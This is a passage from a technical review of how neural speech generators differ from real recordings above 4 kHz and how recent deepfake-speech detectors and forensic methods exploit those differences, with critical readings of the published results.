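If this explanation is right, the older diffusion vocoders produced a surplus of high-frequency energy, and newer ones became harder to detect because they produce less of it.

Grad-TTS and Matcha-TTS used the same type of vocoder, but three detectors had EERs below 4% on Grad-TTS, while none had an EER below 24% on Matcha-TTS. The difference might come from Matcha-TTS's flow-matching model, but it might also come from the voice, the training recordings or the particular trained version of HiFi-GAN. The vocoder tests have fewer confounding differences because each synthetic clip is matched with the real recording it was made from.

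### One older vocoder as training data

The high error rates may partly reflect the detectors' old training data. *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* (Garg, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ShiftySpeech dataset and tested seven detectors, each trained on copies from a single WaveFake vocoder. The tests covered 12 vocoders, including BigVGAN, its relative BigVSAN, Vocos and APNet2, and six kinds of recording.

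The detector trained on HiFi-GAN did best, with an average EER of 9.1%, and the one trained on WaveGlow did worst, at 32.4%. Detectors trained on all the WaveFake vocoders but one averaged about 14% to 15%, worse than HiFi-GAN alone, even when HiFi-GAN was among them. Copies from HiFi-GAN, which was published in 2020, therefore contain traces that carry over to at least some later designs. The averages don't show how well the detector did on BigVGAN or Vocos alone.

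The recordings mattered as much as the vocoders. With the same 12 vocoders, the HiFi-GAN detector had an EER of 1.2% on Japanese studio speech and 17.2% on speech from YouTube. YouTube clips have background noise and lossy compression, both of which affect the high band, but they also differ from studio recordings in speaking style and microphone distance. Garg and colleagues did not separate these causes or test frequency bands.

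### Cleaner training data

A deficit can come from a generator's training recordings rather than its design. In *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Matcha-TTS on about 100 hours of real audiobook speech and another on the same number of clips generated by a larger system, XTTS-v2. The version trained on synthetic speech made fewer word errors, 3.5% against 4.4% on one of the two test sets.

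To explain this, Zhou and colleagues rated both training sets with DNSMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would score a recording from 1 to 5. The synthetic set averaged 3.99 and the real one 3.91. They take this as confirmation that the synthetic speech had less background noise, but the gap is small, and DNSMOS also responds to distortion. On the audiobook test sentences, XTTS-v2 scored 3.80, lower than the real recordings at 3.84, while CosyVoice2 scored 3.87. They did not measure any spectra, so the noise could have been at any frequency.

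They then added recorded noise to the synthetic training set. Results got worse as the noise rose, most clearly once it was less than 30 dB below the speech. With noise 10 to 20 dB below the speech, the damage was negligible only if no more than 0.1% of the clips were noisy. These results give developers good reason to discard noisy recordings or clean them before training, and Zhou and colleagues recommend cleaning up echo too.

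In the same experiment, the DNSMOS scores of the generated speech kept rising as the training data got cleaner, even after the word errors had levelled off. This would be expected if the model reproduced some of the noise in its training data. A generator that ignored noise would have sounded equally clean each time, unless the noise had also damaged its speech.

Filtering the training data can produce a high-frequency deficit that better modelling will not remove. Suppose that in some band above 4 kHz, the pauses are at 20 dB in half of the available recordings and at 40 dB in the other half. If a developer discards the noisy half, a generator that learns the rest perfectly will produce pauses at 20 dB. The pauses in the original collection average 30 dB, so the generator has a 10 dB deficit compared with that collection but none compared with its training data.

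Cleaning the recordings can change the training data more than discarding them does. Noise reduction may weaken an "s" along with the background hiss. Speech restoration uses a network to regenerate a damaged recording as clean speech, often with a vocoder as the last step. The better a text-to-speech system learns from that vocoder output, the more faithfully it will copy any spikes or over-smooth hiss. The same applies to systems trained on other generators' speech, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

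### From 16 kHz to 48 kHz

The sampling rate of the training recordings also limits high-frequency content. A generator trained on speech sampled at 16 or 24 kHz has no examples of frequencies above 8 or 12 kHz, although a higher sampling rate in the output file may hide this. Cai and Ternström (2026), in *Voice Mapping of Text-to-Speech Systems*, used 44.1 kHz files from models trained on 22.05 kHz recordings, so the training data contained nothing in the upper half of the files' frequency range.

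Generators with 44.1 or 48 kHz output can produce frequencies up to 22 or 24 kHz, but speech is very faint near the top of that range. *UDSS-BWE* (2026), a paper on restoring missing high frequencies, summarises earlier measurements of vowels and voiced speech in which the octave from 10 to 20 kHz was on average 5 to 8 dB weaker than the already faint octave below it. Except during sounds such as "s", the microphone's own noise can easily be louder than the voice in that upper octave.

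The mel scale also becomes coarser at higher frequencies. In a spectrogram with 80 mel bands up to 24 kHz, only about 15 cover the range from 12 to 24 kHz, so each is about 800 Hz wide on average. A vocoder therefore has to fill in more of the fine structure there than between 4 and 8 kHz.

Wider output therefore removes one obvious trace, the empty top of the spectrum, but adds a region where noise and texture are harder to get right. Mixed training data could make this harder still. If a 48 kHz collection includes files converted from 24 kHz, the top half of the spectrum will be empty in those files, and a network that averages across the collection will generate too little energy there.

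### Measurements that give a direction

*An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech* (Bhyravajjula, Pandey and Tang, 2026) compared consonants from 11 text-to-speech systems with those in real recordings of the same speakers reading the same sentences. Three of the systems (CosyVoice 2, FishSpeech and Qwen3-TTS) clone voices. All the audio was sampled at 16 kHz, so the results cover only frequencies up to 8 kHz.

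The slope of a straight line fitted to each fricative's spectrum was higher in synthetic speech in 95% of the comparisons with a statistically significant difference. The synthetic fricatives thus had more energy at high frequencies relative to low ones, which is the opposite of what a simple deficit would produce. But they also tended to be quieter overall and to have a slightly lower peak frequency.

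Given these findings, the fake speech could be either louder or quieter than real speech above 4 kHz. For example, if a real "s" rises from 25 dB at 1 kHz to 40 dB at 7 kHz, and the fake rises from 20 to 38 dB, the fake has the steeper slope but is still 2 dB quieter at 7 kHz. Bhyravajjula and colleagues did not equalise loudness, so part of the difference in level may come from the volume of the files.

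The differences were large enough for a small classifier, using six measurements per sound, to separate real from synthetic fricatives with an average AUC of 0.95, for the voice-cloning systems as well as the older ones. It did best on "s", with an AUC of 0.97. But when the researchers trained it on one speech collection and tested it on the other, the AUC dropped to between 0.40 and 0.43. One reason may be that two of the measurements reversed between collections. The spectra of synthetic fricatives varied more from frequency to frequency than those of real ones in one collection, but less in the other.

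The same researchers looked more closely at eight systems trained on LJSpeech in *Spectral Boundary Failures in Voiceless Obstruents Across Modern Neural TTS Architectures* (Bhyravajjula, Tang and Pandey, 2026). Here, whether synthetic voiceless fricatives tended to be louder or quieter than real ones depended on the system. After a vowel, a random voiceless fricative from FastSpeech 2 was louder than a random real one about 74% of the time, compared with 28% for PFlowTTS, a flow-based system. Voiced consonants differed little, so the volume of the files is unlikely to explain this. Since most of the energy of a woman's "s" lies above 4 kHz, FastSpeech 2 probably produces too much high-frequency energy in those sounds and PFlowTTS too little.

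In this second paper, the researchers conclude that all eight systems put too much energy into the low frequencies of voiceless fricatives. That is hard to reconcile with the first paper's definitions, in which a higher slope means more energy at high frequencies. Spectral shape is defined there as a standard deviation, so it can't show whether energy is shifted toward low or high frequencies. Both papers report higher slopes in synthetic fricatives. Unless the second calculated the slope with the opposite sign, its results indicate too little low-frequency energy relative to high-frequency energy.

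Cai and Ternström measured the ratio of power above 2 kHz to power below 1.5 kHz in 100 LJSpeech sentences and in synthetic versions of them. They singled out Glow-TTS, a 2020 system, for its higher ratio in soft speech. The ratio includes all power above 2 kHz, so it is weak evidence about the high band.

None of these studies reports the difference in decibels above 4 kHz between a current generator and matched recordings. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AUDETER*, collected material suitable for measuring it, which they used to train and test detectors. It contains about 4,700 hours of synthetic speech from 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders, including CosyVoice, F5-TTS and BigVGAN. The vocoders copied real clips, so their spectra could be subtracted directly from those of the originals. The text-to-speech systems read the words of the same clips, but the voices and microphones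 may not match, so comparing levels would need the same controls as any other comparison.

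## 2025 and 2026: what current detectors take from the high band

Detectors from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine how the high band varies with the rest of the speech, how much texture the faintest sounds have, or whether narrow peaks appear where a generator's design would produce them. Few rely on the average energy above 4 kHz. Several detectors work well on recent fakes, but most do not show whether those fakes have too little high-band energy or too much.

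### High and low frequencies that vary together

When somebody speaks, the low and high frequencies tend to get louder and softer together. In *SONAR*, Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between the level below 4 kHz and the level from 7 to 8 kHz. It was about 0.6 in genuine speech and close to zero or negative in fakes.

A constant deficit would not affect this measure. Suppose the low band has levels of 60, 50 and 40 dB in three frames and the high band has 30, 20 and 10 dB, which gives a correlation of 1. Lowering the high band by 6 dB in every frame leaves the correlation at 1. If a generator fills the high band with noise unrelated to the speech, the correlation drops to about zero even if the average level is right. A band limit at 7 kHz could have the same effect, because only faint residual noise would remain above it.

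Hidekel and colleagues also found a consistent shift in the energy difference between the two bands. They refer to an "HF hole", which suggests a deficit, but in the text they do not report the shift's direction or its size in decibels.

Their detector has two paths. The content path passes the whole clip to XLS-R, a large speech model pretrained on 128 languages. The residual path first applies 30 short filters, then passes the result to a second copy of XLS-R with its own weights. Each filter is five samples long, and its coefficients must add up to zero, which blocks a constant signal. One filter that meets this condition has the coefficients 0, 0.5, −1, 0.5 and 0. For 16 kHz audio, it multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

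1 − cos(2πf / 16,000)

This is 0.08 at 1 kHz and 1.92 at 7 kHz, so the filter raises 7 kHz by 28 dB relative to 1 kHz. That roughly offsets speech's naturally weaker high band. The zero-sum rule does not guarantee a high-pass filter, though. The coefficients 0.5, 0, −1, 0 and 0.5 also add up to zero, but that filter is strongest at 4 kHz and blocks 8 kHz.

SONAR's training makes the outputs of its two paths more similar for genuine speech and more different for fakes. The difference is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. Training adds a penalty of JS for a genuine clip and 1 − JS for a fake. The trained network shows the intended pattern, but because it was trained to produce it, the pattern is not independent evidence of how natural speech behaves.

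The researchers trained their detector on ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on In-the-Wild, getting an EER of 6.0% in the best of three runs and 6.8% on average. An earlier detector with one XLS-R encoder and the same classifier scored 10.5%. With two encoders but neither the filters nor the extra penalty, the EER was 8.9%, so about a third of the best run's improvement may come from adding the second encoder.

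### What remains above 4 kHz

Hidekel and colleagues tested the high band alone by removing everything below 4 kHz from the In-the-Wild clips. They passed the filtered clips through encoders from ordinary detectors and from SONAR, then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output.

| Encoder | EER | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XLSR-AASIST, ordinary | 32.51% | 0.745 |
| XLSR-AASIST, with SONAR | 26.57% | 0.809 |
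| XLSR-Mamba, ordinary | 29.77% | 0.765 |
| XLSR-Mamba, with SONAR | 26.08% | 0.797 |

The high band still helps to separate these real and fake clips, and SONAR's training makes more of the band's information available. But the ordinary encoders' AUC of about 0.75 is well above chance, so they were not "blind" to the high band, although the paper describes them that way. The linear classifiers were also trained on In-the-Wild clips, so they may have learned that collection's differences in source and compression.

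The high band alone was much less useful than the whole spectrum, with which SONAR had reached 6.0%. The test may understate the high band's value, because the encoders had been trained on speech that included the low frequencies.

In another test, the researchers lowered the sampling rate of the clips from 16 to 4 kHz, and the EER rose steadily from about 6% to about 50%. They take this as proof that SONAR uses high-frequency traces of synthesis. However, a 4 kHz sampling rate removes everything above 2 kHz, including much of the speech itself. They also report that further training on narrowband clips restores most of the accuracy, so the lower frequencies must still contain plenty of evidence.

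SONAR lost fairly little accuracy under neural compression. Without retraining, its EER rose from 6.0% to 8.6% on clips that had passed through the codec DAC. DAC had also been the least harmful of the seven neural codecs that Abdullah and colleagues tested.

### Missing texture in the quietest parts

In *Rethinking Fake Speech Detection*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues divided spectrograms by loudness instead of frequency. They converted each clip to a grid of 200 frequencies by 324 moments in time and counted how many of the 64,800 points fell into each loudness range.

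Real speech had more points at very low levels, below about −60 dB on the paper's scale, than speech from any of the seven WaveFake vocoders. Five of the six vocoders in LibriSeVoc, another set of copied recordings, showed a similar pattern. The exception was WaveRNN, which also boosted the high frequencies. Clones from five commercial web services followed the usual pattern, averaging 1,325 points in the quietest range, compared with 2,308 for real speech.

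A lower count in the quiet range doesn't necessarily mean less energy, although the paper describes it as a lack of detail and energy. Every clip has the same number of points, so a point missing from the quiet range must be in another range, and it may be louder. In the clones from the web services, the middle range held 26,689 points, compared with 25,010 in real speech.

Smoothing can produce this pattern without changing the average energy. Suppose a recording contains ideal hiss with an average power of −58 dB. Because hiss fluctuates, the share of points below −65 dB is

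1 − e^(−10^(−0.7)) ≈ 18%

A generator that produced perfectly smooth hiss at −58 dB would have no points below −65 dB. But making the real hiss 3 dB louder would also nearly halve the share of points below −65 dB, to about 10%. The counts alone can't distinguish missing texture from a higher noise floor, so Liu and colleagues also compared patterns of neighbouring points. In the WaveFake data, these patterns differed clearly between real and fake speech at low levels but much less at high levels, which supports the missing-texture explanation.

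This resembles the claim that generators ignore background noise, since both concern the faintest parts of a recording. But the counts mostly show fewer points at very low levels. A generator that left out the noise would normally produce more, because its pauses would be quieter, unless those points fell below the counted range.

The method doesn't assume that the missing texture lies at high frequencies, since quiet points also occur in pauses and between the harmonics of a voice. But in WaveFake, the gap was largest at about 5 to 7 kHz.

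Liu and colleagues suggest that training neglects quiet sounds because errors in loud ones add more to the penalty, though this doesn't hold for penalties calculated in decibels. They also point to phase errors and upsampling.

Their detector receives eight versions of each spectrogram. The first contains only points below −70 dB, and each later version adds louder ones until the spectrogram is complete. Some networks examine the versions separately, and for these an error on the quietest version counts six times as much as one on the complete spectrogram. Others treat the eight versions as frames of a video. The table compares the detector's EER with that of the best alternative in each test.

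| Test | Layer method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One unfamiliar vocoder, WaveFake | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| One unfamiliar vocoder, LibriSeVoc | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained on LibriSeVoc, tested on WaveFake | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Trained on English, tested on Japanese | 12.6% | 6.1% |
| Trained on Japanese, tested on English | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Trained on ASVspoof 2019, tested on ASVspoof 2021 | 18.0% | 16.8% |
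| Five web voice-cloning services | 8.3% | 21.8% |

The method transferred very well between vocoders that copied the same recordings, but much less well to a different dataset or language. The web test is the closest to practical use, with EERs from 4.5% for PlayHT to 12.6% for Speechify, but it was small, with 104 genuine clips and 130 clones from 13 people. The volunteers recorded themselves on laptops, phones and USB microphones, while the clones came directly from the services, so differences in recording noise may have helped the detector.

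The detector doesn't depend only on the quietest points. When the researchers replaced the two or four quietest layers of WaveFake copies with layers from real speech, the EER stayed between 0.6% and 2.6%. The network may have used louder sounds, or it may have detected a mismatch between the replaced layers and the rest.

### Fingerprints from average spectra

Average spectra remain useful for recognising a particular generator. Pizarro, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Synthetic Speech*, compute the mean log spectrum of a clip, E(x), and subtract the mean log spectrum of a filtered version:

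R = E(x) − E(f(x))

The filter f either removes most of the sound above 1 kHz or passes the clip through the neural codec EnCodec. A generator's fingerprint is the average of R over many of its clips. The method measures how far a new clip's R is from that fingerprint, allowing for the normal variation at each frequency.

It's not obvious why the 1 kHz filter works. An ideal filter would lower each frequency by the same number of decibels in every clip, so the subtraction would leave only the filter's own properties. In practice, leakage from the strong low frequencies puts a floor under the filtered spectrum, so R probably shows how far the original rises above that floor at frequencies above 1 kHz. For LJSpeech, the frequency bins are about 170 Hz apart, which is too coarse to resolve narrow spikes, so the fingerprint mainly describes the broad shape of the spectrum.

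Pizarro and colleagues tested ten generators on the LJSpeech voice: six GAN vocoders (including HiFi-GAN, Avocodo and BigVGAN), the flow model WaveGlow, the diffusion systems FastDiff and ProDiff, and a hybrid of signal processing and neural networks. With the 1 kHz filter, the AUC for distinguishing one generator from another, or from real speech, was at least 0.99 for every pair. With EnCodec, it was as low as 0.80 for some pairs.

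These results help explain why BigVGAN had seemed so hard to detect. Gasenzer and Wolter's Fourier detectors, trained on an older vocoder, had mostly missed its copies. A fingerprint made from BigVGAN's own clips separated them from real speech with an AUC of 1.00. BigVGAN's ordinary Fourier spectrum therefore still contained a clear trace, but a different one from the older vocoder's.

The fingerprints were less distinctive on ASVspoof 2019, which has many speakers. Average AUCs for six attacks ranged from 0.97 to 1.00, but the AUC for one pair of attacks was only 0.77. For attacks A16 and A19, removing the sound above 5 kHz and measuring the change gave average AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99. Doing the same with the sound below 5 kHz gave 0.91 and 0.98, so neither band was essential.

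To recognise fakes in general, the researchers compared each clip with all ten fingerprints and called it synthetic if one matched closely. This was right 97.4% of the time, and a small neural network using the same measurements was right 99.7% of the time. Both methods had examples from every generator in the test, which an examiner facing a private or unreleased system would not have. When background noise was more than 15 dB below the speech, the average AUC for recognising a generator stayed above 0.80, but even an AUC of 0.80 is weak for serious casework.

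### Peaks at predicted frequencies

*Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, from September 2026, uses the design of a generator to choose which frequencies to check. OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system, has the same upsampling factors and output rate as MelGAN, so it too may produce a spike at 5,512.5 Hz. From several decoder designs, the researchers derived 23 such frequencies between 1 and 7.95 kHz. At each one, they compare the strongest of three neighbouring frequency bins with the typical level 4 to 40 Hz away, so a general deficit or surplus of energy has little effect.

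Because peak strength varies between generators, the detector also uses other peaks, cepstral coefficients and how fast the spectrum changes. It combines all these measurements in a set of decision trees of only 151 KiB. The paper gives no error rate for the predicted peaks alone, so their contribution is unknown.

The researchers trained and tested the detector on Tortoise, MeloTTS, CosyVoice, OpenVoice, Fish-Speech, StyleTTS2 and ParlerTTS. Its EER was 0.021%, the same as that of AASIST, a much larger neural detector. But the genuine clips came from different collections than the fakes, and nobody matched their loudness or silences, so differences in preparation may explain part of this result.

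When the researchers left one generator out of training and tested on it, the EER ranged from 0.014% for CosyVoice to 6.7% for MeloTTS and averaged 2.9%. Without retraining or changing the threshold, the original detector also caught 99.5% of clips from CosyVoice2, 90% from VibeVoice, 89% from Chatterbox and 82.5% from Qwen3-TTS. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine audiobook clips. AASIST caught every fake from these four systems but flagged 9.3% of the genuine clips.

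### Three detectors with different cues

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (June 2026), Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues studied three detectors that all use the pretrained speech model WavLM but differ in the classifier that follows it. They used integrated gradients to find the moments that most affected each score, and three experts described what was happening at those moments in 100 clips from ASVspoof 5.

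AASIST often responded to silence and background sound, including unusually clean pauses. CA-MHFA responded mainly to short faults in individual sounds, especially fricatives such as "s". SLS responded to word endings and broad irregularities in the spectrum, including missing bands and unnatural high-frequency energy.

The researchers then altered the whole evaluation set to test these descriptions. The table gives EERs.

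| Alteration | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06% | 5.26% | 3.98% |
| Silences made more like typical genuine silence | 5.08% | 5.32% | 4.54% |
| Loud speech sounds smoothed over | 17.81% | 5.17% | 4.03% |
| 1–1.6 kHz weakened | 4.53% | 5.55% | 4.53% |
| Loudness differences reduced | 6.78% | 7.67% | 7.32% |

The first two alterations changed WavLM's output rather than the sound itself. At its original threshold, AASIST accepted 99.99% of fakes as genuine once their silences resembled those in genuine clips. SLS accepted 47% and CA-MHFA only 5.5%. AASIST's EER hardly rose, however, because the scores of genuine clips shifted too, so with a new threshold it could still tell most fakes from genuine clips.

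Staněk and colleagues reduced the loudness differences within each clip by turning down sounds above −20 dB and then raising the whole clip by 10 dB, which also made the background noise louder. False alarms rose to between 8% and 12% across all three detectors, while the share of missed fakes barely changed. Since AASIST flagged more genuine speech as fake when the noise was louder, it doesn't follow a simple rule that less noise means a fake.

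The experts noticed the same weakness in heavily compressed genuine clips, including some sent through an 8 kHz telephone codec. All three detectors often misclassified these clips as fake. None of the alterations isolated the high band, so the study can't show how much missing high frequencies contributed to these errors.

### Muting one band at a time

Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, published in October, did test separate bands. Their clips mixed speech with background events, either of which could be real or fake. One detector used XLS-R as its front-end and another used Whisper, a model trained to transcribe speech. Two more used Qwen2-Audio, a language model that receives sound through a Whisper encoder. The researchers muted one band at a time in the test clips without retraining the detectors. These are the EERs for three of the detectors:

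| Detector and fake component | Nothing muted | 0–0.8 kHz muted | 5.6–7.2 kHz muted | 7.2–8 kHz muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, speech | 21.2% | 32.5% | 24.7% | 22.4% |
| Whisper, speech | 23.2% | 26.7% | 24.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech | 23.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 21.3% |
| XLS-R, background | 9.5% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 26.2% |
| Whisper, background | 8.3% | 18.3% | 13.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio, background | 12.9% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 20.7% |

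For fake speech, XLS-R depended mainly on the lowest band, while the Whisper detector's performance fell most without the highest band. Ge and colleagues conclude that the front-end determines which frequencies a detector uses. The difference between XLS-R and Whisper supports this, but Qwen2-Audio, which also has a Whisper encoder, recognised fake speech slightly better without the highest band. How a detector is adapted to its task therefore seems to matter too.

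The top band was far more important for recognising fake background events, so a detector that relies on 7.2 to 8 kHz may be responding to a synthetic door slam or traffic noise rather than to the voice. The averages for fake speech also depend heavily on SoulX-Podcast, a generator absent from the training data. Its EERs were between 37% and 50% with nothing muted, compared with under 10% for the other two sources.

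All these tests stop at 8 kHz because the detectors, like SONAR, the layer method and the decoder screen, take audio sampled at 16 kHz. Downsampling a 48 kHz recording to that rate discards the upper two thirds of its frequency range, including the frequency at which women's "s" peaks on average.

Training can also change which bands a detector uses. In *Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, a Politecnico di Milano thesis, Pletti found that two convolutional networks relied more on low and high frequencies than on those in between. The 2023 band study had likewise found the lowest and highest bands most useful. After training on spectrograms whose frequency bands no longer fitted together, the networks used the spectrum more evenly and performed better on unfamiliar attacks and telephone audio. SONAR also makes a detector less dependent on its training data, but does so by learning from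 how well the bands fit together.

### Vowels as forensic evidence

Forensic phoneticians already compare speakers by their formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. The first formant mainly reflects tongue height, and the second reflects how far forward the tongue is. In *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether formants can also help detect cloned voices. They cloned six speakers with ElevenLabs and Parrot AI, then compared formants measured at the middle of each vowel with long-term measures of formants, pitch and the spectrum.

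For each feature and speaker, they trained one statistical model on real speech and another on clones. The two models together give a likelihood ratio, here with genuine speech on top. The researchers scored these ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ · [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for real speech + mean of log₂(1 + LR) for clones]

A system that always gives a ratio of 1 has a cost of 1, and a lower cost is better. Confident mistakes raise the cost sharply. If a real vowel gets a ratio of 1/9, its term is 3.3, compared with 0.15 for a ratio of 9.

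The researchers also tried to tell apart two genuine recordings of the same speaker, usually made more than three years apart. The table gives results for one speaker, using recordings from YouTube.

| Feature | Cllr, real or clone | EER, real or clone | EER, two genuine sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel in "book" | 0.258 | 5.8% | 16.8% |
| Vowel in "see" | 0.404 | 10.5% | 20.8% |
| Long-term formants | 0.661 | 21.1% | 28.3% |
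| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 0.761 | 27.5% | 37.2% |
| Long-term pitch | 0.898 | 38.1% | 37.4% |

The vowels were more useful than the long-term measures. For a second speaker, the vowel in "book" again did best, with an EER of 7.3%, compared with 32.6% for long-term formants. But the same vowel also separated genuine sessions from one another fairly well, so a difference from one older recording is weak evidence of cloning. Yang and colleagues chose the two best vowels for each speaker after testing them all, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

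The study offers little support for a large high-frequency deficit in these clones. The cepstral coefficients covered frequencies up to 8 kHz but distinguished real speech from clones poorly. In plots of mel-band energy for two speakers, each clone closely resembled its original, and the two speakers differed much more from each other.

### What an expert could explain in court

Yang and colleagues argue that forensic evidence must be explainable and open to cross-examination, and write that no court has accepted a deep-learning detector as decisive evidence. The methods differ in how much an expert could explain without relying on a network's score.

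| Evidence | What an expert could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel formants | The vowels don't match the speaker's usual articulation | Needs genuine recordings from several sessions |
| Predicted peaks | A narrow tone lies where a known decoder could create one | The peak may be weak, or resampling may remove it |
| Generator fingerprint | The average spectrum closely matches clips from a named system | Needs examples from that system and a fairly clean recording |
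| Quiet texture | Faint parts of the spectrogram are unusually smooth | Noise reduction or compression may also smooth them |
| SONAR | High and low frequencies vary together less than usual | The final score comes from two large networks |

Formants have the clearest physical meaning, and they largely survive a telephone call. A predicted peak is also easy to demonstrate, especially if the expert names the frequency before measuring it. But its absence doesn't show that a recording is genuine, because many generators produce no strong peak.

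An expert could still use an opaque detector by measuring how often genuine and fake clips with a similar history receive a comparable score. This would give the court a likelihood ratio but would not explain which sound caused the score. The defence could reasonably ask whether the detector had responded to the voice or to the effects of recording and compression.
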